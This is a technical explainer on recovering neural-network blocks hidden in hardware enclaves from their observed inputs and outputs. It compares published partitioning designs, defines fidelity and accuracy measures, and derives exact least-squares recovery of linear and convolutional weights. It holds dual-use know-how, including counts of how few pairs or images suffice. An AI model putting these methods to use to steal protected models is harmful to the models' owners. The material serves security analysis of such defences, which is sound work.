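# Recovering a hardware-shielded neural network block from its observed inputs and outputs

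## What an attacker sees when part of a model runs in an enclave

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a region of a processor whose code and memory the rest of the machine cannot read, even when an attacker has taken over the operating system. Researchers have proposed using enclaves to protect neural networks, especially those that a company installs on its customers' devices, where the device's owner could otherwise copy them. Enclaves are small and slow, so most of these proposals put only part of the network inside. The rest runs on the ordinary processor and the graphics chip (GPU), which together with the operating system make up the untrusted side. Whoever controls the untrusted side may be able to record the shielded part's inputs and outputs, and may try to rebuild the shielded part from them.

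Companies still have reasons to put models on devices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) lists faster responses, lower network traffic and rules that restrict sending health or financial data to outside servers. Unprotected models are easy to steal. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun et al., 2020) cites a study of mobile apps in which 41% of the models were stored unencrypted in the application package.

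### Layers, activations and pairs

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector) and outputs another, and the vectors passed between layers are the network's activations. Most of the computing happens in linear layers, which multiply the incoming activation x by a table of learned numbers, the weight matrix W, and usually add a fixed vector, the bias b. A nonlinear function f normally follows, so the output is y = f(Wx + b).

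A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Take a weight matrix with rows (1, −2) and (3, 1), no bias, and the input (1, 1). The multiplication gives (−1, 4), and the ReLU turns that into (0, 4). An attacker who sees only (0, 4) learns that the first neuron (one row of the matrix together with its ReLU) had a weighted sum of zero or less, but not its exact value. Without the ReLU, every output would be a weighted sum of the inputs, and the attacker could find the weights by solving simultaneous equations. Convolutional layers, which are common in image models, are also linear. They apply one small set of weights, called a kernel, to every patch of the image.

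On each run, the vector entering the shielded block and the vector leaving it form a pair. Given many pairs, an attacker can build a replacement block by regression, choosing weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between its outputs and the recorded ones over all pairs. Distillation is closely related. It trains a student network to imitate a teacher network's outputs instead of learning from human-made labels. The student usually copies the final predictions of a whole model, but when the teacher is a shielded block, its outputs are activations, and distilling it amounts to regression on the pairs.

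Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *TEESlice* why the enclave boundary needs protection. If the enclave holds one convolutional layer and its input and output are unencrypted, the attacker can collect input-output pairs and solve a linear equation for the weights, under the exact conditions derived below. If it holds several layers, including nonlinear ones, the attacker can use the pairs to train what they call shadow models. They do not test this reasoning. The attacks they ran start from the weights left on the GPU and the model's labels, and do not use the pairs.

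### Why designers split a model

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cites a slowdown of up to 50 times for running a whole network in an enclave, a figure from Slalom, an earlier system that divides work between enclave and GPU. The paper's own measurements, on a desktop with an Intel enclave and a GTX 1080 graphics card, showed slowdowns of about 76 times for AlexNet, 66 for VGG16 and 37 for ResNet18. AlexNet, an older image classifier, processed 6.56 images a second in the enclave and 495 on the unprotected GPU.

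On small devices, memory is the tighter limit. The development board used by both Sun and colleagues and Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020, *DarkneTZ*) leaves about 14 megabytes for trusted applications, while AlexNet takes up 242. On another board, with 5 megabytes of secure memory, Mo and colleagues found that an output layer of 1,000 neurons filled 4 megabytes. Limits like these often restrict the shielded block to one or a few layers, which helps the attacker because a small block has fewer weights to recover.

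Linear layers are the natural part of a model to run outside the enclave. Sun and colleagues report that these layers hold around 95% of the parameters and take 99% of the running time in MobileNets, a family of image models for phones.

Some recent NVIDIA server chips extend the protection to the GPU itself, so designers who can afford them don't have to split the model. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), which calls plain partitioning by layers "crude", describes such chips as beginning to run entire large models securely. But Li and colleagues priced one of them, the H100, at about $30,000 in June 2024, against less than $2,000 for a high-end consumer card without the feature. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, by Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, still found mature support largely confined to recent server-grade NVIDIA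 parts. On a phone or an ordinary desktop, the designer still has to choose which parts of the model to put in the enclave.

### Five ways to split, and what each leaves in view

Zhang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues in the extended version of the same study, sort the published designs into five types and rebuild one system of each type. They assume the attacker is the device's owner or malicious software that controls the operating system. The attacker can work out the architecture of the whole model, including the shielded part, but cannot look inside the enclave. Li and colleagues do not consider side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing.

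| What the enclave holds | System rebuilt | Block's true input | Block's true output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep layers | DarkneTZ (last layer) | Visible | Only as the model's prediction |
| Shallow layers | Serdab (first four layers) | Visible to a device owner | Visible |
| Intermediate layers | SOTER (a random 20% of layers) | Disguised | Disguised |
| Largest weights, plus ReLU layers | Magnitude (top 1% of weights) | Encrypted | Encrypted |
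| Nonlinear layers, with obfuscated linear layers outside | ShadowNet | Masked | Masked, except the final prediction |

When the enclave holds the deep layers, those nearest the model's output, the attacker can read the block's input because the untrusted side computed it. In DarkneTZ, the enclave reads the last untrusted layer's activation from a buffer in shared memory. The block's output is harder to get. It is also the output of the whole model, so the user must receive something, but the designer decides how much. Mo and colleagues tried returning the top class with its score, the top five with theirs, and the scores for all classes. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user gets only the label, and they support this with a check of 24 widely downloaded Android apps, all of which returned only a label. With 100 classes, a label carries at most 6.6 bits, whereas the full output would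 be 100 real numbers.

Putting the shallow layers in the enclave is the opposite case. Serdab was designed for a cloud server that should not see the customer's photo, where the untrusted side would get the block's output but not its input. On a device that the attacker owns, the attacker supplies the input. Li and colleagues also list no protection for the activation that leaves the fourth layer. The attacker therefore sees complete, undisguised input-output pairs, which no other type of split in the table exposes.

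A shielded block in the middle of the network would also expose its inputs and outputs if nothing disguised the traffic. In Zhang and colleagues' four-layer example, the enclave holds the first ReLU and the second convolution, so the GPU computes the block's input and needs its output. SOTER disguises the traffic by multiplying the weights of the offloaded layers by a scalar. Li and colleagues note in a table that it "morphs" the intermediate results, and they warn that someone may crack the operation. If the disguise were only one fixed constant on each side of the block, the attacker would have input-output pairs that are correct up to a single overall factor, because multiplying a vector by a constant only rescales it. If the constant changed on every run, each pair would have its own unknown factor.

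Magnitude shields the ReLU layers and the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, which are scattered over many matrices. It protects the traffic with a one-time pad, a random mask used only once. In Zhang and colleagues' design, which also uses such a pad, the enclave rounds the activation h to 8-bit integers, adds a random vector r modulo a large prime, and sends only the sum to the GPU. The sum h + r looks like noise to the attacker. The GPU applies the linear layer g and returns g(h + r). Because g is linear, the enclave can subtract g(r), computed in advance, to recover g(h). Computing g(r) takes as much computation as running the layer, and every run needs a fresh r. The *Precomputed Noise* attack targets designs that reuse precomputed noise to avoid this work.

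ShadowNet instead keeps the ReLU layers in the enclave, though they have no weights to steal, and sends the valuable linear weights to the GPU in altered form. It sends each kernel w as λw + f, where λ is a random scale and f is a random kernel, and a layer with 64 kernels may be sent with 76. The enclave also masks the activations, except for the model's input and final output, which the attacker already knows. In a network with more than one linear layer, no linear layer has both its input and its output unmasked.

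Later designs for language models mostly follow ShadowNet's pattern. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the threat model for this pattern. For a weight matrix W and an input X, the enclave releases an obfuscated matrix W̃ and the GPU returns the product XW̃. The enclave then recovers XW with little computation and keeps it inside. The attacker can record every tensor that crosses the boundary, including a new version of W̃ each time the enclave changes its keys.

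ArrowCloak, one such scheme, lets the enclave recover the true output with little computation. As Liu and colleagues describe it, each column w of the weight matrix leaves the enclave as pw + qv, where p and q are secret numbers specific to that column and v is a secret vector shared by all columns. The enclave also shuffles the columns. To undo the obfuscation, it needs only one matrix-vector product, Xv, plus some scaling and reordering. The attacker never sees XW, so they can't recover W by regressing outputs on inputs. Attacks in this setting target the obfuscated weights instead, as Liu and colleagues' own attack does without querying the model.

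This holds for one linear layer at a time, but it may fail for larger pieces if the inputs are sent unmasked. Suppose two linear layers have a nonlinear function between them. The enclave recovers the first layer's product, applies the nonlinear function and sends the result out as the second layer's input. If that input is unmasked, the attacker sees both the first layer's input and the nonlinear function of its hidden product, which form an input-output pair for the linear layer and nonlinearity combined. In Zhou and colleagues' introduction, the GPU computes on obfuscated inputs, while their formal model simply lists "the released input" among the things the untrusted side sees. The protection against such pairs depends on whether an implementation masks the inputs it releases.

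### How fast pairs accumulate

Where true values do cross the enclave boundary, an attacker can collect input-output pairs quickly. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carry one activation vector per token through the network. Some blocks process each token's vector separately, using the same weights every time. Such a block gives 500 pairs for a 500-token text, and 500,000 pairs for 1,000 texts of that length. If each vector has 768 four-byte numbers, the pairs take up about 3 gigabytes. Some pairs are less useful than others, because similar words in similar contexts produce similar vectors.

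Images behave the same way at a single convolutional layer. A kernel that moves across a 32-by-32 image one pixel at a time, with padding at the edges, produces 1,024 outputs, each paired with its own patch of the input. Zhang and colleagues allow their attacker to query the model with less than 1% as many examples as its training set holds. For CIFAR-100, a standard collection with 50,000 training images, that means fewer than 500 images, which sounds strict. Yet 500 images would yield 512,000 patch pairs at such a layer. A limit on queries that badly hampers someone training on labels barely touches someone who can read a boundary. (Neighbouring patches overlap, so again these are not independent examples, and when the block stacks several convolutions the relevant patch grows.)

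For an attention layer, one observation is a sequence of token vectors with its outputs, rather than a single token's input and output. Attention is the operation through which a transformer, the architecture of today's large language models, passes information between tokens. The layer's weights are in linear projections that turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. These projections work on one token at a time, but the layer then compares queries with keys and uses the results to mix the values across positions. The output at position 40 therefore depends on the vectors at other positions as well. An attacker who recorded only vector 40 going in and coming out would see the same input produce different outputs in different texts, and no function of a single token could fit those records.

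So each example has to be a whole sequence, and 1,000 texts of 500 tokens give 1,000 sequence pairs. This reduces the attacker's data by less than a factor of 500, because each pair still contains 500 output vectors for the replacement to match. In models that look only at earlier tokens, every opening stretch of a text also works as an example. If the enclave boundary came directly after the projections, leaving the queries, keys and values visible, the attacker could again count each token as an example.

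### Passive pairs and chosen inputs

All the pairs counted so far are passive, meaning that the attacker only observes them while the model runs on ordinary text or images. A chosen input is a vector that the attacker designs and feeds directly to the shielded block to learn more from each run. Li and colleagues give an example in which the attacker changes the enclave's input slightly, watches how the output changes, and works towards the hidden function step by step.

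Normal use of an enclave gives an attacker at most passive input-output pairs. Zhou and colleagues assume this in their threat model, where the attacker is "honest-but-curious", meaning that the device follows the protocol and the owner only records. A dishonest owner might be able to do more, depending on what the enclave verifies. A design like DarkneTZ takes its input from shared memory, and an attacker who controls the operating system can write any vector there. Li and colleagues list no integrity check for DarkneTZ or Serdab. They also know of no formal guarantee for any design that cuts the network at a single point, because the untrusted part contains nonlinear layers that the usual checks cannot handle.

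Designs that send only linear layers to the GPU can check its results. In Freivalds' algorithm, the enclave holds a random secret vector s and the precomputed product Ws. When the GPU returns y as the product of h and W, the enclave checks whether y·s equals h·(Ws), which takes two dot products instead of a matrix multiplication. A tampered y almost certainly fails the test. A simpler method is to send the same input several times and compare the answers, using masks that make the repeats look different so that an attacker can't recognise them and alter them all in the same way. Not every system includes such a check. Sun and colleagues put integrity outside ShadowNet's scope and refer to Slalom's verification method, although Li and colleagues list ShadowNet as using Freivalds' algorithm in their table.

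An attacker who owns the device can go beyond observing the block without tampering with it, by choosing the texts and images that go into the model. Integrity checks do not prevent this. If the enclave shields the first layers, the model's input is the block's input, so the attacker can set it pixel by pixel. If the block is deeper in the network, the attacker has less control because they reach it only through the layers before it. But if those layers run outside the enclave with readable weights, the attacker can search offline for an image whose activation at the block's input is close to the vector they want.

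## Three measures of a successful replacement block

Whether a replacement block is good enough depends on what the attacker wants it for. An attacker who plans to sell a copied app needs a model that does the job about as well as the original, while one who wants to know what the owner's training put into the weights needs the weights themselves. The usual terms for these goals come from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which studied attackers that query a complete model from outside. Its definitions also apply to a shielded block if "input" and "output" mean the activations entering and leaving the enclave.

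### From exact weights to task accuracy

The most demanding goal is exact extraction, a replacement with the same architecture and the same weights. Jagielski and colleagues call this goal a strawman, because input-output behaviour cannot single out one set of weights in a ReLU network. Take a hidden neuron with incoming weights (1, −2) and an outgoing weight of 3. On the input (3, 1) its weighted sum is 1, so it passes on 3. Double the incoming weights to (2, −4), halve the outgoing weight to 1.5, and the neuron still passes on 3, and it matches the old neuron on every other input too. The attacker also can't tell the order of the hidden neurons, or whether the network contains a dead neuron that never affects the output. "Recovered weights" can therefore only mean weights that match up to rescaling and reordering. (This freedom applies to neurons hidden inside the block. If the block is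 a single layer, the recorded output fixes the order and scale of every neuron that ever fires.)

A replacement block is functionally equivalent to the original if it gives the same output on every possible input, even if its weights differ. This is the hardest goal that input-output pairs alone could achieve, and meeting it guarantees a perfect score on every other test of behaviour. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of weights, so no known method can check it efficiently in every case. Researchers usually test a sample of inputs instead. If two models agree on 10,000 random test inputs, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of inputs from the same distribution, but the test gives no such assurance about other inputs.

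Fidelity can be measured on a sample of inputs. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a similarity function, and tries to make the replacement's outputs as similar as possible to the original's on inputs from that distribution. Jagielski and colleagues use a similarity function that is 1 if the two models choose the same class and 0 otherwise. The choice of distribution matters at least as much as the choice of similarity function. Natural images or texts fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, so fidelity on them is much easier to reach than equivalence. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, gives the example of a copied decision tree that matches the original on natural data but misses whole branches that no natural input reached. The review favors an additional test on uniformly sampled inputs when an attacker claims to have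 recovered the function.

Task accuracy compares the replacement's outputs with the correct answers, not with the original's outputs. This is the easiest goal because the copy doesn't have to reproduce the original's mistakes, and it can even be more accurate than the original. Fidelity and task accuracy conflict on inputs that the original gets wrong, because a copy can't both match the original there and be correct.

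Some papers use these terms differently. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) defines "extraction accuracy" as how closely the copy's predictions match the target's on a test set, which most other authors would call fidelity. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) uses accuracy and fidelity as Jagielski and colleagues do, and adds transferability, the rate at which inputs that fool the copy also fool the original.

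### Formulas for a block

A shielded block usually puts out a vector, not a class, so the basic measure is a distance. Write g for the shielded block, ĝ for the replacement, and h₁, …, hₙ for recorded inputs that the attacker kept out of training. Each output yᵢ = g(hᵢ) has d numbers. The mean squared error is

MSE = (1 / nd) · Σ ‖ĝ(hᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

An MSE of 0.01 means nothing until one knows how much the outputs vary. If each output number has a variance of 1, the replacement misses 1% of the variation. If the variance is 0.01, the replacement does no better than a block that ignores its input and always returns the average output. Dividing by the variance removes this problem:

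normalised error = Σ ‖ĝ(hᵢ) − yᵢ‖² / Σ ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²

Here ȳ is the average output. A value of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the score of the constant block. Many papers report R², which is 1 minus this ratio, but they don't all use the same denominator. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) divides by the sum of the squared outputs, which is equivalent to using the variance only if the outputs average zero. If the outputs have a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, a block that always returns 10 has an R² of 0 with the variance as the denominator and 0.99 with the sum of squares.

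The other two measures need the whole model. Let M be the model with its original block and M̂ the same model with the replacement inserted. The agreement rate is the share of test inputs on which both choose the same answer:

agreement = (1/n) · Σ 1[top answer of M̂ on xᵢ = top answer of M on xᵢ]

Agreement compares only the top answers of the original and the copy, which for a language model would be their most likely next tokens. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) therefore also reports the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to each possible answer. The divergence is zero only if all the probabilities match.

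The last measure is the change in the whole model's loss, ΔL = L(M̂) − L(M), where L is the average penalty for giving low probability to the correct answer. It measures task performance more finely than accuracy does, and it can be negative. Interpreting it requires a baseline, such as the loss with the block deleted or replaced by something useless. Csiszárik and colleagues report a baseline for their experiments on connecting two networks. With no adjustment at the join, the cross-entropy (the same kind of penalty, measured against the second network's own predictions) averaged 6.99 for one architecture and 0.36 for another. An increase of 0.3 would be small for the first architecture but nearly total failure for the second.

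Agreement has a ceiling below 100% if the original's answers are partly random. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) studies a network whose random encoding can give the same image different labels on different runs. The paper queries each input 25 times and records how often the most common label appears. Averaged over inputs, that frequency is the highest agreement any copy could expect to reach when each input is queried once. The same correction would apply to an enclave that added random noise to a block's output.

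### How far accuracy and agreement can differ

Suppose the original and the copy are each right on 90 of 100 inputs. They agree on all 100 if they give the same wrong answers on the same ten inputs, but on only 80 if their mistakes fall on different inputs. In general, two models with accuracies a and b agree on at least a fraction a + b − 1 of the inputs and at most 1 − |a − b|.

These limits also make a raw agreement rate easy to misread. Stanton and colleagues imagine three models, none trained to imitate another, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The best can agree with the worst on at most 60% of inputs, but must agree with the middle one on at least 70%. As a control, they distil a second student from a different teacher by the same procedure and check how often it agrees with the first teacher. Only agreement above that level is evidence of copying. *A Functional Perspective on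 Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) counts knowledge as transferred only when a student is more similar to the teacher than control students are, by a statistically significant amount. It also separates agreement on the teacher's correct answers from agreement on its errors, which is useful for attacks because shared errors are better evidence of copying.

The gap between accuracy and fidelity is sometimes small. Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy of a CIFAR-10 image classifier using 4,000 of the original's outputs plus unlabelled images. The copy was 93.29% accurate and agreed with the original 93.99% of the time, while the original was 95.75% accurate. Given only those two accuracies, agreement could have been anywhere from 89.0% to 97.5%.

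Models disagree more on inputs unlike natural data. Jagielski and colleagues trained classifiers on the same labelled set of clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The models were about 90% accurate. When both the weights and the order differed, the models agreed on 93.4% of test images, 67.1% of images altered to fool the original, and 60.2% of uniformly random inputs. When both were the same, leaving only small variations in the GPU's arithmetic, test agreement rose only to 93.7%. Later work such as *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) repeats the 93.4% as the maximum fidelity that a learned copy reached in Jagielski and colleagues' study. That figure comes from one small task and is not a general limit. A copy in the same study reached 97.6% agreement on a dataset of house numbers.

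### Distillation when the student could match the teacher exactly

Stanton and colleagues gave the student exactly the same architecture as the teacher, so that a perfect copy was possible, and tested whether training would find it. It nearly did in the easy case, where the teacher was LeNet-5, a small early image network, trained on only 200 handwritten digits to 84% to 86% accuracy. They distilled this teacher into the student using the full set of 60,000 digits and up to about 698,000 further images of characters. The student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images.

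The results were different for ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, on CIFAR-100. When the researchers enlarged the training set with images from a generator, test agreement rose but stayed below 80%. The student was more accurate than its teacher when there were few extra images, and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's as agreement improved. With a teacher that averaged the predictions of five networks, the best of many ways of varying the training images brought agreement to 86%, and students of a different teacher often came close to the same figure.

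Even on the examples it had trained on, the ResNet-56 student with 50,000 generated images matched its teacher only 95% of the time. In a simpler test with ResNet-20, training for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training data from 78.95% to 83.3%. The student's initial weights mattered much more. When the student started from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones, it settled on a poor solution if the teacher's share was 25% or less, but reached nearly 100% agreement if the share was 37.5% or more. Starting from the teacher's own initial weights made no difference (77.1% test agreement against 77.2%).

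These students saw only final predictions and had to learn the whole network. An attacker with input-output pairs sees every number that leaves the block, and the block is usually only a few layers deep, so the low agreement rates don't transfer directly. The cause probably does. A student with enough capacity and plenty of data can still fail to find the teacher's function because optimization gets stuck. An attacker who knows the public model that the owner fine-tuned may have a head start like the 37.5% mixture, although Stanton and colleagues didn't test that case.

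Language models also show only a loose link between imitation and performance. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between teacher-student agreement and student performance on mathematical and commonsense reasoning. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues from this kind of evidence that a retained task score should not be the default proof that distillation worked.

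### What later layers do to a block's error

A replacement's error passes through the rest of the model before anyone sees an answer. Let e = ĝ(h) − g(h) be the error on one input. A linear layer with weight matrix W can lengthen a vector by at most a factor ‖W‖, called its spectral norm, and a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. If k such layers follow the block, the error in the final scores is therefore at most

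‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₖ‖ · ‖e‖

With five later layers of norm 2, an error of length 0.01 can grow to at most 0.32. No class score moves by more than 0.32, so the model's answer cannot change on any input where the top score leads the runner-up by more than 0.64. The cross-entropy loss also changes by at most 0.64. For a layer with a skip connection, which adds its input to its output, the factor is 1 + ‖W‖ instead of ‖W‖. The bound does not cover attention layers, which multiply activations by one another and have no fixed maximum factor.

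The bound describes the worst case, and the actual effect depends on the direction of the error. Suppose the next layer has a single row of weights, (1, −1). The error (0.1, 0.1) disappears, because 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The error (0.1, −0.1) has the same length but becomes 0.2, the most that the bound allows. A ReLU can also remove an error. If a neuron's sum is −3, an error of 0.5 in that sum leaves the output at zero. Both errors in the example have the same MSE. Two replacement blocks with equal MSE can therefore do very different amounts of damage, and a block with a larger MSE can do less.

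### Joining two networks with a fitted layer

Experiments on joining networks show how much this matters in trained models. Csiszárik and colleagues took two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights, and cut both at the same layer. They connected the front of one to the back of the other with a single fitted linear layer and left everything else frozen. Like a replacement block, the fitted layer has to produce activations that the later layers can use.

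They fitted the joining layer in two ways. Least-squares matching (also called direct matching) makes the layer's outputs as close as possible to the second network's own activations, as an attacker does when regressing on input-output pairs. Task-loss matching runs the joined network, compares its predictions with the second network's, and adjusts the joining layer to reduce the difference. An attacker could do the same with a shielded block if the layers after it run on the untrusted side with readable weights.

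On ResNet-20, task-loss matching reached almost the second network's full accuracy at most layers and about 80% of it at the worst one. Least-squares matching did clearly worse, working fairly well at many layers but collapsing at several others. A further test on a 10-layer network started from the least-squares solution and continued training on the task loss. R² was bound to fall, because training had started at its best value, but the cross-entropy fell too, so the joined network's predictions improved as its activations moved away from their targets.

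The poor least-squares results may not apply to an attacker. A linear layer between two different networks may be unable to match the target activations exactly, but a replacement block with the original's architecture can, since the original weights would do so. Regression on input-output pairs therefore has a better chance than these experiments suggest, and the mismatch matters most when the fit is imperfect.

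Task-loss matching can also succeed without reproducing a layer's normal activations, because the joining layer can find unnatural ones that happen to lead the later layers to the right answer. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and joined layers in every combination, including layers of the same network. Any sensible measure should find that a layer resembles itself most. Under task-loss matching, this happened for 63.75% of layers in ResNet-18 and 24.17% in the vision transformer, compared with 100% in both under direct matching. They also trained detectors to separate a layer's normal activations from unusual ones. Task-loss matching mostly produced activations that the detectors could tell apart from normal ones, often perfectly, while the joined networks still classified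 well.

A replacement trained on the task loss could also have a ΔL near zero while its function differs widely from the shielded block's. A large ΔL is more reliable, and Balogh and Jelasity accept it as evidence that two layers are not functionally similar.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, describe task-based matching as potentially too "forgiving" and direct matching as potentially too "penalizing", and look for measures between the two. One of their alternatives adds up the normalised error at the join and at every later layer except the last, so an error counts for more if the later layers amplify it. They also fit the joining layer on artificial images that the front network represents almost exactly as it represents the real ones. If the back network relies on features that the front network ignores,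 the joined model does worse on real test images. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that two sets of activations are functionally similar for a task only if good joining layers exist in both directions.

### Matching the measure to the harm

Jagielski and colleagues divide attackers by motive into theft and reconnaissance. A thief who wants to use or resell the model needs task accuracy, or a small ΔL, on the inputs that customers will send. Fidelity adds little, and copying the original's errors is a drawback. Zhou and colleagues apply this kind of criterion, counting an attack as successful if the copy's accuracy is within a set tolerance of the original's. Meeting this standard can take few queries. On the house-number dataset, Jagielski and colleagues needed only 250 of the original's answers, plus unlabelled images, to train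 a copy with 95.82% accuracy, against 97.36% for the original. *SoK* recommends reporting fidelity as a curve against the number of queries, because a single final score doesn't show whether an attacker needed ten queries or millions.

Reconnaissance means using the copy to prepare another attack, for example by crafting adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The attacker needs fidelity near the points where the original changes its answer. Test-set agreement is a poor guide to this fidelity, as the drop from 93.4% to 67.1% on altered images showed, and task accuracy is an even worse one. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) compared a student trained without a teacher (70.03% accurate) with three distilled students of about the same accuracy (69.23% to 70.05%). Adversarial images made for the teacher fooled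 the distilled students more often than the student trained without a teacher. Jagielski and colleagues also computed the weights of small digit classifiers almost exactly, and every adversarial image they made using those copies also fooled the original.

An attacker who crafts such inputs usually follows the model's slope, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the output fastest. A replacement can have nearly the right values but the wrong slope. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 1. MSE on ordinary pairs wouldn't reveal this error, so the attacker should also compare how the replacement and the original block respond to small changes in their input. Membership inference, an attempt to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, depends on the model's confidence, so KL divergence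 is more relevant than agreement for this use.

If the goal is to read private weights, the only direct measure is the distance between the recovered and true weights after matching the order and scale of the neurons. Exact functional equivalence would be nearly as good when the function determines the weights up to neuron order and scale. High fidelity on natural inputs is much weaker evidence, and so is a low regression error, because a student can fit its input-output pairs closely with the wrong weights.

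## Algebra: recovering linear and convolutional blocks exactly

With enough input-output pairs from a single linear layer, the simultaneous equations mentioned earlier have only one solution, the original weights. The attacker then doesn't need to train a replacement. The attacker can tell from the recorded inputs alone whether the system has one solution or many.

### Solving for one linear layer

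Take a layer y = Wx + b with d inputs and m outputs. Append a 1 to every input, so that the bias becomes one more weight. Stack the n appended inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs as the rows of a matrix Y. The unknowns go into a matrix Θ with one column for each output neuron, holding that neuron's d weights and its bias. The pairs then give

XΘ = Y

Least squares picks the Θ that minimizes the sum of squared differences between XΘ and Y. Heath, in *Scientific Computing*, derives the solution geometrically. The sum is smallest when the leftover error Y − XΘ is at right angles to every column of X, which means Xᵀ(Y − XΘ) = 0. Rearranging gives the normal equations:

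XᵀXΘ = XᵀY

If XᵀX has an inverse, the solution is Θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. Since the outputs came from a real linear layer, the true weights are a solution and fit the data with no error apart from rounding. They are the only solution exactly when the appended inputs span d + 1 dimensions. If the inputs span fewer, there is a nonzero vector v with Xv = 0, and adding any nonzero multiple of v to any column of Θ gives a different layer that fits every pair equally well.

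Geometrically, the inputs must not all lie on one flat surface. If each input has two coordinates, the attacker needs three points that are not on one line. Suppose the shielded layer computes y = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3. The inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give 5, 2 and 4. The differences 4 − 2 and 4 − 5 give the weights 2 and −1, and substituting these into any of the three equations gives the bias 3. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on one line and give 3, 4 and 5. From these the attacker learns only that the bias is 3 and that the two weights add up to 1.

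The number of outputs doesn't change how many pairs are needed, because every pair gives one equation for each output neuron. A dense layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million unknowns, yet 769 independent pairs determine all of them. If each token gives one pair, two texts of 500 tokens are more than enough, and a laptop can solve the system in seconds. The attacker needs extra pairs to test the fit, because 769 independent equations in 769 unknowns have an exact solution even if the block isn't linear.

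Choosing the inputs doesn't lower the count below d + 1 runs. One run with a zero input gives the bias, and d more runs, each with a 1 in a different coordinate and zeros elsewhere, give the columns of W once the bias is subtracted. Halikias and Townsend (2022), in *Structured matrix recovery from matrix-vector products*, cite a theorem by Otto that explains why observed pairs are usually as good as chosen ones. If some set of s inputs determines every matrix in a family whose entries depend linearly on its parameters, then almost every other set of s inputs does too. "Almost every" refers to vectors spread over the whole space, and real activations may not be spread that way.

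### Convolutions

A convolutional layer's activation consists of several grids of numbers, called channels. A 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels computes each output number from a 3×3 patch of all 64, so each output channel has 9 × 64 = 576 weights and a bias, or 577 unknowns. A padded 32×32 activation contains 1,024 patches and gives up to 1,024 equations, so one image could be enough to solve for an output channel's unknowns. A dense layer reading the same activation would have 65,536 inputs and need 65,537 input-output pairs.

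Halikias and Townsend count the products needed to recover matrices with repeated entries, including those of one-channel convolutions. One product determines an N×N circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above it shifted one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A Toeplitz matrix, which has the same shifts without the wraparound, takes two. Halikias and Townsend prove that a family whose entries depend linearly on p parameters needs at least p/N products. A Toeplitz matrix has 2N − 1 parameters, so one product is not enough when N > 1.

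Having more equations than unknowns is necessary but not sufficient, because the equations must also be independent. *Distributed Layer-Partitioned Training for Privacy-Preserved Deep Learning* (Yu, Chou and Chang, 2019) solves the reverse problem of reconstructing a private image from a convolution's outputs when the kernels are public. It counts equations and unknowns in the same way and asserts, without proof, that the equations are independent because of "the nature of the convolutional operation". When recovering weights, their independence depends on the image.

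Equations from overlapping patches can still be independent. With a one-dimensional kernel of width 2 and a bias, the signal 3, 1, 4, 1 gives the patches (3, 1), (1, 4) and (4, 1), which do not lie on a line, so they determine the two weights and the bias. The signal 1, 2, 3, 4 gives (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4), which lie on a line and so do not determine them. Smooth image regions are close to the second case, because neighbouring values hardly differ. A channel that is zero over the whole image gives no information about the nine weights applied to it. An attacker who can read the inputs can compute the rank of the 1,024-by-577 matrix of patches and add images until the rank reaches 577.

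The layer's settings change the count as follows, for a 32×32 input with 64 channels.

| Layer | Unknowns per output channel | Equations per image | Images needed, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3×3, padded | 577 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 3×3, no padding | 577 | 900 | 1 |
| 3×3, padded, stride 2 | 577 | 256 | 3 |
| 3×3, padded, 4 groups | 145 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 3×3, padded, 64 groups | 10 | 1,024 | 1 |

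Padding surrounds the activation with known values, usually zeros, so the 124 edge positions still give valid equations. These can be especially useful, for example when a channel has the same value everywhere. The attacker can then learn only the sum of the channel's nine weights from interior patches. At the edges, the zeros remove some of those weights from the sum, so the attacker can solve for all nine if the bias is known.

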